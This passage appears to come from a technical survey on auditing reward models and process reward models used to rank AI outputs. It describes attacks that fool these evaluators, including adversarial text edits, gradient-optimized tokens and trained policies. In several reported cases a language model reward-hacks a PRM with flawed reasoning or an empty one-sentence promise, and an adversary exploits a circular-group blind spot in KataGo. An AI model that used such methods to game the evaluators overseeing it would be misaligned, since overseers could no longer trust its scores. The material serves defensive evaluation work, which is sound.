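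The table lists the best published scores for evaluators with up to 8 billion parameters and for much larger or general-purpose models. The PRM scores come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Test set | Best small evaluator | Best large model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) | 82.1 (LMUnit, 72B) |
| RMB | 69.3 (Skywork-Reward, 8B) | 73.8 (GPT-4o) |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 (GPRM, 4B, and GenPRM, 7B) | 87.9 (o1-mini) |
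| PRMBench | 73.9 (GPRM, 4B) | 70.3 (Gemini 2.0 Thinking) |

The large models in the last three rows date from 2024, and those in the first row date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current large models probably do better. Still, the table shows that a small evaluator trained for the job can match a much larger model that wasn't trained for it. But relative performance varies widely by category. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18 points at staying on topic and trails it by 12 in maths. On PRMBench, a widely used 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scores 71.0 for soundness but 49.0 for spotting redundant steps, so a search that relies on it may do little to discourage padding.

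The GPRM scores depend on the evaluator having the rest of the solution when it judges each step. A test set supplies complete solutions, but candidates in beam search are unfinished, so the generator would have to complete each one before GPRM could score it.

Results in maths also don't carry over well to other subjects. Sun and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,595 solutions in science and logic, and both PRMs and general-purpose language models were much worse at finding errors than in maths. PRMs tended to miss errors, while language models tended to report errors that didn't exist.

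For a search, missed errors are usually worse than false alarms. A bad option that scores too high can be selected, but if a good option scores too low, the search can often select another good one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about training, and accepts slightly more false alarms in exchange for far fewer missed errors. The argument is weaker when good options are rare. If only one of 64 partial solutions can lead to the right answer, a false alarm on that one makes the search fail. An overseer should therefore record both error rates as well as the F1.

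### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether an evaluator's preferences survive ordinary variations in text. These are milder than the deliberate attacks in adversarial tests such as PRM-BiasBench. Five of the ten variations affect the user's prompt:

- extra emphasis, such as quotation marks around the instruction
- odd spacing around punctuation
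- an irrelevant username
- an irrelevant web link
- typing errors.

The other five change the answers by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text into another language, or translating, lengthening and formatting it all at once.

For each pair, the method calculates the evaluator's confidence in the better answer, σ(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after the change. Comparing the two values can reveal a weakness before it reverses any ranking. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

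To test whether chance could explain the drop, the method randomly flips the signs of the pairs' differences and recalculates the test statistic, a scaled version of the average drop. It repeats this B times. If the variation has no effect, a rise in confidence is as likely as an equal fall, so the flipped data show what chance alone would produce. If c of the B repeats give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

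Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a flawless evaluator would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports. It sorts the p-values from the L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is at most αk/L, and reports the weaknesses with the k smallest p-values. With ten tests and α = 0.05, a single weakness is reported only if its p-value is at most 0.005, but two are reported if both p-values are at most 0.01. Zang and colleagues also adjust the thresholds by group, making them more lenient for groups with many apparent weaknesses.

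One audit covered 26 reward models. In its table for chat questions, 22 models had at least one significant weakness, and 15 had weaknesses in both groups of variations, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 21. Translating the answers lowered confidence in all 22, replacing key words with synonyms did so in 20, and adding an irrelevant link after the prompt did so in 13. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 had significant weaknesses under six of the ten variations. Reward models were much more stable on maths and code.

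A drop does not always indicate a fault in the evaluator, because a synonym can change the meaning and a translation can remove differences in style that made one answer better. People should check a sample of the edited pairs before attributing the drop to the evaluator.

Zang and colleagues also trained language models against five reward models with few weaknesses and five with many, in both clean and perturbed conditions. The more weaknesses a reward model had, the worse its perturbed version did against the clean one (a rank correlation of −0.88). Because the test used only ten reward models, chosen from the two extremes, this correlation probably overstates how well the audit would separate typical ones.

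Edits can also test the selection rule. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted a step from a solution, had the PRM score the shortened version, and added it to a pool of 32 candidates. Multiplying the step scores favours shorter solutions, so deleting a step that scored 0.9 raises the product by 11% if the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) removes this advantage.

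Across seven evaluators and two sets of maths problems, the edit changed the winner 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance. With this PRM and unedited pools from MATH-500, the two rules chose right answers to 372 and 369 of the 500 problems, but they chose different solutions to 216 problems.

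### Why average accuracy is a weak guide

Suppose an evaluator ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its top score to any answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of the generator's answers, all of them bad. On random pairs, the evaluator is right about 98% of the time. But when it picks the best of 256 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one contains the phrase and a bad answer is selected. An evaluator that gets 10% of pairs wrong, but only when the two answers are almost equally good, would be far safer.

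In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well an evaluator's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the reference judge and the other nine as evaluators, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a language model once against the evaluator and once against the judge, and compared the gains in the judge's score.

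More accurate evaluators generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Evaluators with similar accuracy still often led to very different results. With one reward model as the judge, more search caused almost no decline in true quality, but with another, quality declined under nearly every evaluator, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. If the errors were independent Gaussian noise, accuracy alone would determine how much of the score gain was real, so these evaluators must have had other kinds of error too.

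The judges were also reward models, and random label reversals only crudely imitate the errors in human labels. Real evaluators probably differ in more ways than these ten did, which would make accuracy an even weaker guide.

Malik and colleagues report a stronger link. They used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and a model's average result correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. This is good evidence that the test can screen out poor evaluators for small searches. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and a search over 16 answers rarely exposes errors that affect one answer in a thousand.

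Test scores are less useful for choosing among good evaluators or predicting the results of training. When Malik and colleagues trained language models with PPO, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the top scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

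Using more answers per prompt helps somewhat. For the same total number of answers, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions by using more answers per prompt than by using more prompts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that lists of answers usually predicted best-of-5 results better than pairs did.

### How rare errors add up

Suppose an overseer tests 3,000 random answers and finds no false high scores, meaning bad answers that score high enough to win a search. If the true rate of false high scores is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, N tests with no false high scores limit the rate to about 3/N at 95% confidence.

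Even at a rate of 0.1%, a search over 10,000 options would contain ten false high scores on average. The next table shows how quickly the risk grows with the search budget. The last column gives the number of clean tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of searches contain a false high score.

| Search budget | Chance of at least one false high score at a rate of 0.1% | Clean tests needed |
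|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 935 |
| 256 | 23% | about 15,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 584,000 |

Even a perfect result on all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions would therefore be too little evidence for a search over 256 options. It also would not be direct evidence about the deployed system, because the calculation assumes that the test items come from the same source as the search options.

### Test items from the top of the search

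An overseer can find errors much more efficiently by running the deployed system at its full budget on new problems and having the reference judge grade the winning answers. If none of 300 winners is bad, the overseer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of searches fail. With a budget of 10,000 options per search, getting the same assurance from random answers would require grading about 3 million of them and finding no bad ones. The evaluator still has to score 3 million options during the 300 searches, but the judge has to grade only the 300 winners.

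The right sample size depends on the question:

- **Showing that failures are rare.** To show that the failure rate is below p, grade about 3/p winners and hope for no failures. One failure among 300 raises the upper limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.
- **Estimating a common failure.** If about 10% of winners are bad, measuring the rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 winners.
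- **Comparing two budgets.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, grade about 680 winners at each budget. Using the same problems for both usually reduces this number.

These figures count problems, not answers. Ten high-scoring answers to one problem may all share the same mistake, so they provide much less information than the top-scoring answers to ten different problems. It also helps to include one random answer from each pool as a baseline, without telling the judge which answer is which. For beam search, the sample should include the top-scoring partial solutions at each step, since a bad choice at one step may leave no good final answers to grade.

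This approach can be reconciled with the results of Wen and colleagues. They found that, for best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the better answer in each pair was middling and the worse one was poor. Pairs that included the very best answers were more useful for PPO. But they sorted answers by the judge's score, whereas the winners of a search are the answers with the highest *evaluator* scores, many of which may be mediocre. They were also predicting average performance, not looking for rare failures. A sensible test set would include both ordinary pairs and winners.

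Bad winners make good permanent test items, especially when paired with a good answer from the same pool. But they don't allow a fair comparison between the old evaluator and a new one, because they were chosen from the old evaluator's failures and may miss different errors in the new one. Each new evaluator needs a fresh set of winners from its own searches.

### Tests for values as well as correctness

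An evaluator can be good at recognising correct answers and still give higher scores to answers its designers would object to. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ranked the ten best reward models in their tests separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. Models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other, so choosing a model by its average score could select one that is weak at either.

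*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social bias, and examined five leading reward models in detail. All five usually preferred safe responses (84% to 92%) and actions that follow social norms (88% to 95%).

The bias results were less reassuring. In one test, the evaluator chose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of a text. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the stereotyped one in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupation, but in 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. These opposite biases cancelled out in the overall rate, which was 51%. Among 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

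A second test changed only the pronouns in sentences about people at work. ArmoRM, another of the five, showed almost no gender bias on this test, though it had shown the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the first. An overseer who had run only the pronoun test would have approved it. Explaining why the two results differ would require inspecting the model's internals as well as its scores.

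General test scores did not reliably predict these biases. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to do better on the safety and ethics tests (a correlation of 0.80) and to show fewer racial and religious stereotypes, but the scores had no clear relationship with gender bias.

Some results that seemed to show flawed values were caused by unclear test prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 39% on pairs about everyday morality when the prompt was a generic question, and 99.6% when the prompt stated what kind of answer to prefer. One model also seemed to prefer irrelevant text to stereotyped text, but this preference disappeared when the instruction was clearer.

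Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested only pairs of answers, but search can amplify a modest bias. Suppose half of a generator's answers contain a stereotype, and the evaluator prefers these to otherwise equal answers 64% of the time. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same spread, about three quarters of the winners in a best-of-64 search will contain the stereotype. A value test should therefore also measure how often each kind of answer wins with the search budget used in deployment, and compare that with its share of the generator's ordinary output.

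## Attacking the evaluator to find its blind spots

A fixed test set can reveal only errors that someone thought to include or that turned up by chance. A search favors whatever the evaluator scores highly, so it may reach errors that no test set contains. An audit therefore also needs an attacker, an optimizer that looks for bad options with high scores.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show that a reward model with 100% accuracy on a test set can still score edited versions of nearly all the bad answers above the good ones. They picked 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which every reward model in the study scored the good answer above all three bad ones. They then edited the bad answers step by step, keeping the versions that scored best, and counted a success when a bad answer outscored the good one. Against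 a 3-billion-parameter reward model, simple changes to characters and words succeeded for 93.3% of the bad answers. Word substitutions suggested by another language model succeeded for 99.3%, after about 49 steps on average.

Many of the edited answers were nonsense, though the language model's substitutions were more readable. Some successful attacks may also be harmless, because a substitution can fix a bad answer, for example by correcting a number.

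An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a query, after training it to resist simple edits. A small attack succeeded 9% of the time, while one that could try 16 times as many edited versions succeeded 78% of the time. A low success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many versions the attack could try.

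Minor edits may also be the wrong kind of attack. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that the target evaluator scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the evaluator scores the answer above average and a reference judge scores it about two standard deviations below average. In their controlled experiment, the trained adversary met this criterion on every test prompt. Two older methods, which swap in synonyms or change the style, never met it, even with 50 attempts per prompt. A model trained only to maximise the evaluator's score, for three times as long as was useful, met it on 1.3% of prompts.

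The adversary also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. For example, the models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

The best-known attack of this kind is on KataGo, an open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it combines MCTS with a neural network that suggests moves and scores positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time.

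The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against KataGo with more search.

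The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the second adversary wins. The adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them, and its capture decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the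 capture.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 (patched) |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 (patched), 97.3% of 1,000 (unpatched) |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 (unpatched) |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 (unpatched) |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the attack won 97.3% of its games against it. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 36 of 50 games. That result is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%, which is clearly lower than 97.3%, so the extra search did help.

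The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating scale can describe these results. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. Other people have since used circular groups to beat several more programs, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo.

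Search can correct an evaluator's mistake if it reaches positions that the evaluator judges correctly. KataGo's estimate stays wrong until shortly before the capture, so the search may have to follow almost the whole sequence to find the danger. The same network guides which moves the search explores, and it probably gives too little weight to the moves that would save the ring. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately with more search. Search can therefore reduce a blind spot that the generator and evaluator share, but it may not remove it.

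Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo or analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

### Defences tested in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with the circular attack under way to start 0.08% of the program's training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps per move.

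In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
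| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network type | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new weakness unrelated to circular groups. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. A different adversary showed that the December 2023 network was still vulnerable to circular attacks. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this second adversary's win rate as 65% at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536.

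For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo was good at beating the adversaries it had already met. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, trained outside these rounds with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% at 512 steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defence made some attacks harder.

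For the third defence, the researchers tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up an evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps, but after further training the adversary won 78% at 65,536 steps. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play may be responsible.

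The new circular attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players would find them all about equally easy to stop, but KataGo didn't generalise well from one version to the next. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that this kind of training could be more effective if the attacks were more varied and took less computation to find.

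*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Over 720 games that began with a circular group already on the board, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. This looks promising, but they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the vision transformer also did well against the original adversary until Tseng and colleagues adapted the attack.

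Reward models for text may be easier to defend. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the evaluator's training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the evaluator, and trained a new adversary against it. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. This is stronger evidence of robustness than surviving a replay of the old attack, but an attack can also fail because the adversary's training got stuck. In the nine-round Go experiment, three adversaries did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, so the earlier failures had not shown that those versions were robust.

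### Three levels of attack on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs for maths with three increasingly strong methods: edited examples, optimized inputs and trained policies. The PRMs were two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the paper used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. For the Qwen model, which looks for the first error, it used the lowest step score.

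The first level was a set of controlled edits to solutions from ProcessBench. Both 7-billion-parameter PRMs passed the style tests, in which rephrasing a solution, reordering it within steps, or changing its length moved the average score by at most 0.04. The next table shows the average change in score after edits that should have lowered it a lot.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
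| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pairing the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen was better at detecting errors in the reasoning, but its scores barely changed when the question was missing. The results for unrelated questions are unclear because the paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalising them and Qwen as largely missing them, while the averages suggest the opposite.

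At the second level, the researchers used the evaluator's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score. They optimized up to 100 extra tokens to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

| Evaluator | Original score, 2024 | Best score after attack, 2024 | Original score, 2025 | Score with the 100 tokens, 2025 |
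|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack on the small Skywork model worked almost as well on the new problems, so it exploited a general weakness. The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool. The attack on Qwen did worse than adding nothing.

Eight solutions are a very small sample, and the two failed attacks do not show that those models are robust. For the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens gave a slightly lower score than 50, which suggests that the optimizer didn't find the best available input. Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen resisted because only its lowest step score counts, so raising one step's score helps little if another's falls. The Qwen attack also put the tokens before the solution instead of after it, so the attacks differed as well as the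 evaluators.

At the third level, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The trained policy fooled the Qwen PRM fastest, even though that PRM had resisted the gradient attack. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

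The language model exploited the Skywork evaluator by writing elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the Qwen evaluator by writing a single sentence that said it would solve the problem, then stopping. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM designed to detect errors has nothing to penalise. A simple check that each solution contains a final answer would block this exploit, though the language model might then find another.

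To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the Skywork-trained model's answers without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

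This was a harsh test because such a small generator probably had little chance of raising its score by solving AIME problems. A generator that could solve more of them might have improved for a while before it began to exploit the evaluator.

### Whether larger evaluators are harder to fool

Results from the two Skywork PRMs suggest that a larger evaluator is safer, and Gao and colleagues found that larger evaluators could withstand more search, but other attacks show no such pattern. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of a newer Skywork reward model, from the family that leads RewardBench 2. The table shows each attack's success rate in per cent.

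| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 86.0 | 57.3 | 84.0 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Substitutions suggested by a language model | 95.0 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.01 |

The first three attacks succeed when a bad answer overtakes a good one, and the last succeeds when an irrelevant sentence raises a good answer's score. The 3-billion-parameter model was the least vulnerable to edits, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest.

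*HARVE* (2026) reports a similar result for eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each test pair contained a sound answer and one that exploited a common weakness of reward models. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of exploit than several smaller models, including one with 3 billion parameters. Every model was weak against at least one kind of exploit, and a few did worse than chance on particular exploits.

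Even a very large evaluator can be easy to exploit, as Bukharin and colleagues showed by attacking a 340-billion-parameter model. Within one model family, size may help against a particular attack, but an overseer shouldn't assume that replacing a small evaluator with a larger one will remove the blind spots.

### Choosing an attacker

Attackers differ in the access they need and in the options they can reach.

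| Attacker | Access needed | Options it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside opponent | A way to submit moves or text, and ideally a copy of the system to practise on | Situations that rarely or never came up in training |
| Gradient method | The evaluator's weights | Almost any input, including text that no generator would write |
| Trained policy | The evaluator's scores | Fluent text that the original generator would almost never write |
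| The system's own search | The deployed system | Options that the generator already produces often enough to appear within the search budget |

A system that only uses best-of-n may be in less danger than a successful gradient attack suggests. Suppose the generator writes an answer that exploits the evaluator once in a billion samples. If each search draws 10,000 samples, about one search in 100,000 would include that answer. But if the designers train the generator on the evaluator's scores, the same answer could become its usual response.

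The failure of one attack is also only weak evidence that others will fail. The Qwen PRM resisted the gradient method but gave a perfect score to an empty promise. Bukharin and colleagues found that ordinary training against an evaluator rarely exposed errors that a dedicated adversary found every time. Similarly, a defence against one attack can give little protection against another. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model heavily against gradient-guided swaps, the success rate of those swaps fell from 95.3% to 42.0%, but substitutions suggested by a language model still worked 89.7% of the time, down from 99.3%.

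The choice of attacker should therefore depend on how people will use the system. For best-of-n with a fixed generator, the most relevant attacker is the system's own search at its full budget, with a reference judge grading the winners. If outsiders can submit text for the evaluator to rank, the audit also needs an attacker that edits or writes such text. If the scores will be used to train a generator, Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial training run before deployment, which should track accuracy separately from the evaluator's score. A gradient attack is also useful where the weights are available, because it can reveal weaknesses that the current generator is unlikely to reach.

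After any repair, the auditor should train a new attacker as well as replay the old one. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by how much computation an attacker needs to win. This is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows whether a defence has increased the computation needed for the next attack.

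## Inspecting what the evaluator has learned

Tests and attacks find options that an evaluator overrates, but they don't show why. Inspection is meant to show which properties of an option raise its score. This might be easier for a small evaluator than for a large language model, because it has fewer parameters and produces one number instead of text. How far this is true depends on the method, since some methods need only the scores and others need the network's weights.

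### Relating scores to features of the text

An auditor who sees only scores can list features that might matter, such as a positive tone, mark which texts have each one, and fit a linear regression:

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error.

Each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how many points that feature adds when the others stay the same. The constant α differs for each prompt, so the regression compares answers to the same prompt.

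*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model. The second had also trained on 160,800 pairs of conversations from which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. The designers wanted two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and positive tone.

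With the extra training, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The trained model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The evaluator had therefore moved in the intended direction, but it still gave extra points for eloquence.

It also ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. This figure comes from directly comparing scores with labels, not from the regression. The table splits the pairs by how the two versions ranked them. GPT-4 had no preference in 73% of all pairs, so the last column covers only those in which it preferred one conversation.

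| Before the extra training | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

In most cases where the evaluator still disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 did too. Some of the 26% is therefore probably label noise, although GPT-4 and the evaluator could share a bias.

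Revel and colleagues then had another language model change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in tone had a significant effect. The odds of a new misranking rose by 12 to 13% when the preferred text became less positive or the rejected one more positive.

A regression can't find a feature that nobody listed, and some feature labels change when a different language model assigns them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations of why one answer outscored another. In one of its tests, a judge checks whether an explanation describes a real difference between the two answers. An explanation could pass this test even if the difference had no effect on the score, so an auditor should also edit the answer and see whether the score changes.

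### Scoring every one-token answer

An auditor who can score any text doesn't have to choose features in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

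Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma favoured "love", while the one built on Llama put "freedom" ahead of "love". The bottom of the ranking was mostly violent words and slurs for the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama model. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data.

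They also compared the models with visitors to a website who had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts through 1.8 million pairwise choices. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th. The visitors' ranking is an imperfect standard because they were not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, but a gap this large deserves investigation.

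Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive or negative a word's meaning was, this effect was significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, and in two when it asked for the best. Preference training should not reward a word for being common, so the effect may be left over from the underlying language model.

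The scan covers every one-token answer to one question, but Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which requires the model's weights. In the small Gemma model, the three-token answer "** LIFE.", which includes asterisks used for formatting, scored about twice as high as "LOVE" alone. Even a complete scan of single tokens can therefore miss what earns the highest scores in longer text.

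### Values inherited from the language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated the difference between "love" and "freedom". They took words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, such as success) and *communion* (relationships, such as friendship), and ranked them with ten reward models, using 54 versions of a question.

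Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The same difference appeared in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To compare two language models, one can treat the difference between them as a reward. If one gives a token probability p and the other gives it probability q, then log q − log p shows how strongly a reward would have to favour that token to turn the first model into the second. The raw difference exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

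½(p + q)(log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log difference of 6.9 but a weighted score of 0.000003. One that rises from 10% to 40% has a log difference of 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. In the comparison from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest.

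The ten reward models also differed in their training, so the researchers trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap in values was widest at the start of training. With one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through, then stopped shrinking. In their experiments, roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000.

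Some public reward models showed a large gap even after training on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write. These experiments measured only two kinds of value, mostly through one-word answers. Still, they show that retraining on the same preference data may not preserve an evaluator's values if its developers switch base models, so it would be sensible to scan the evaluator before and after the switch.

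### Probes and attention patterns in chess networks

An auditor with access to the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) can test for a particular concept. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict the concept from the activations. For example, the auditor could train a probe to predict which side has more pieces, then test it on new positions. McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probes to trace how AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts during training.

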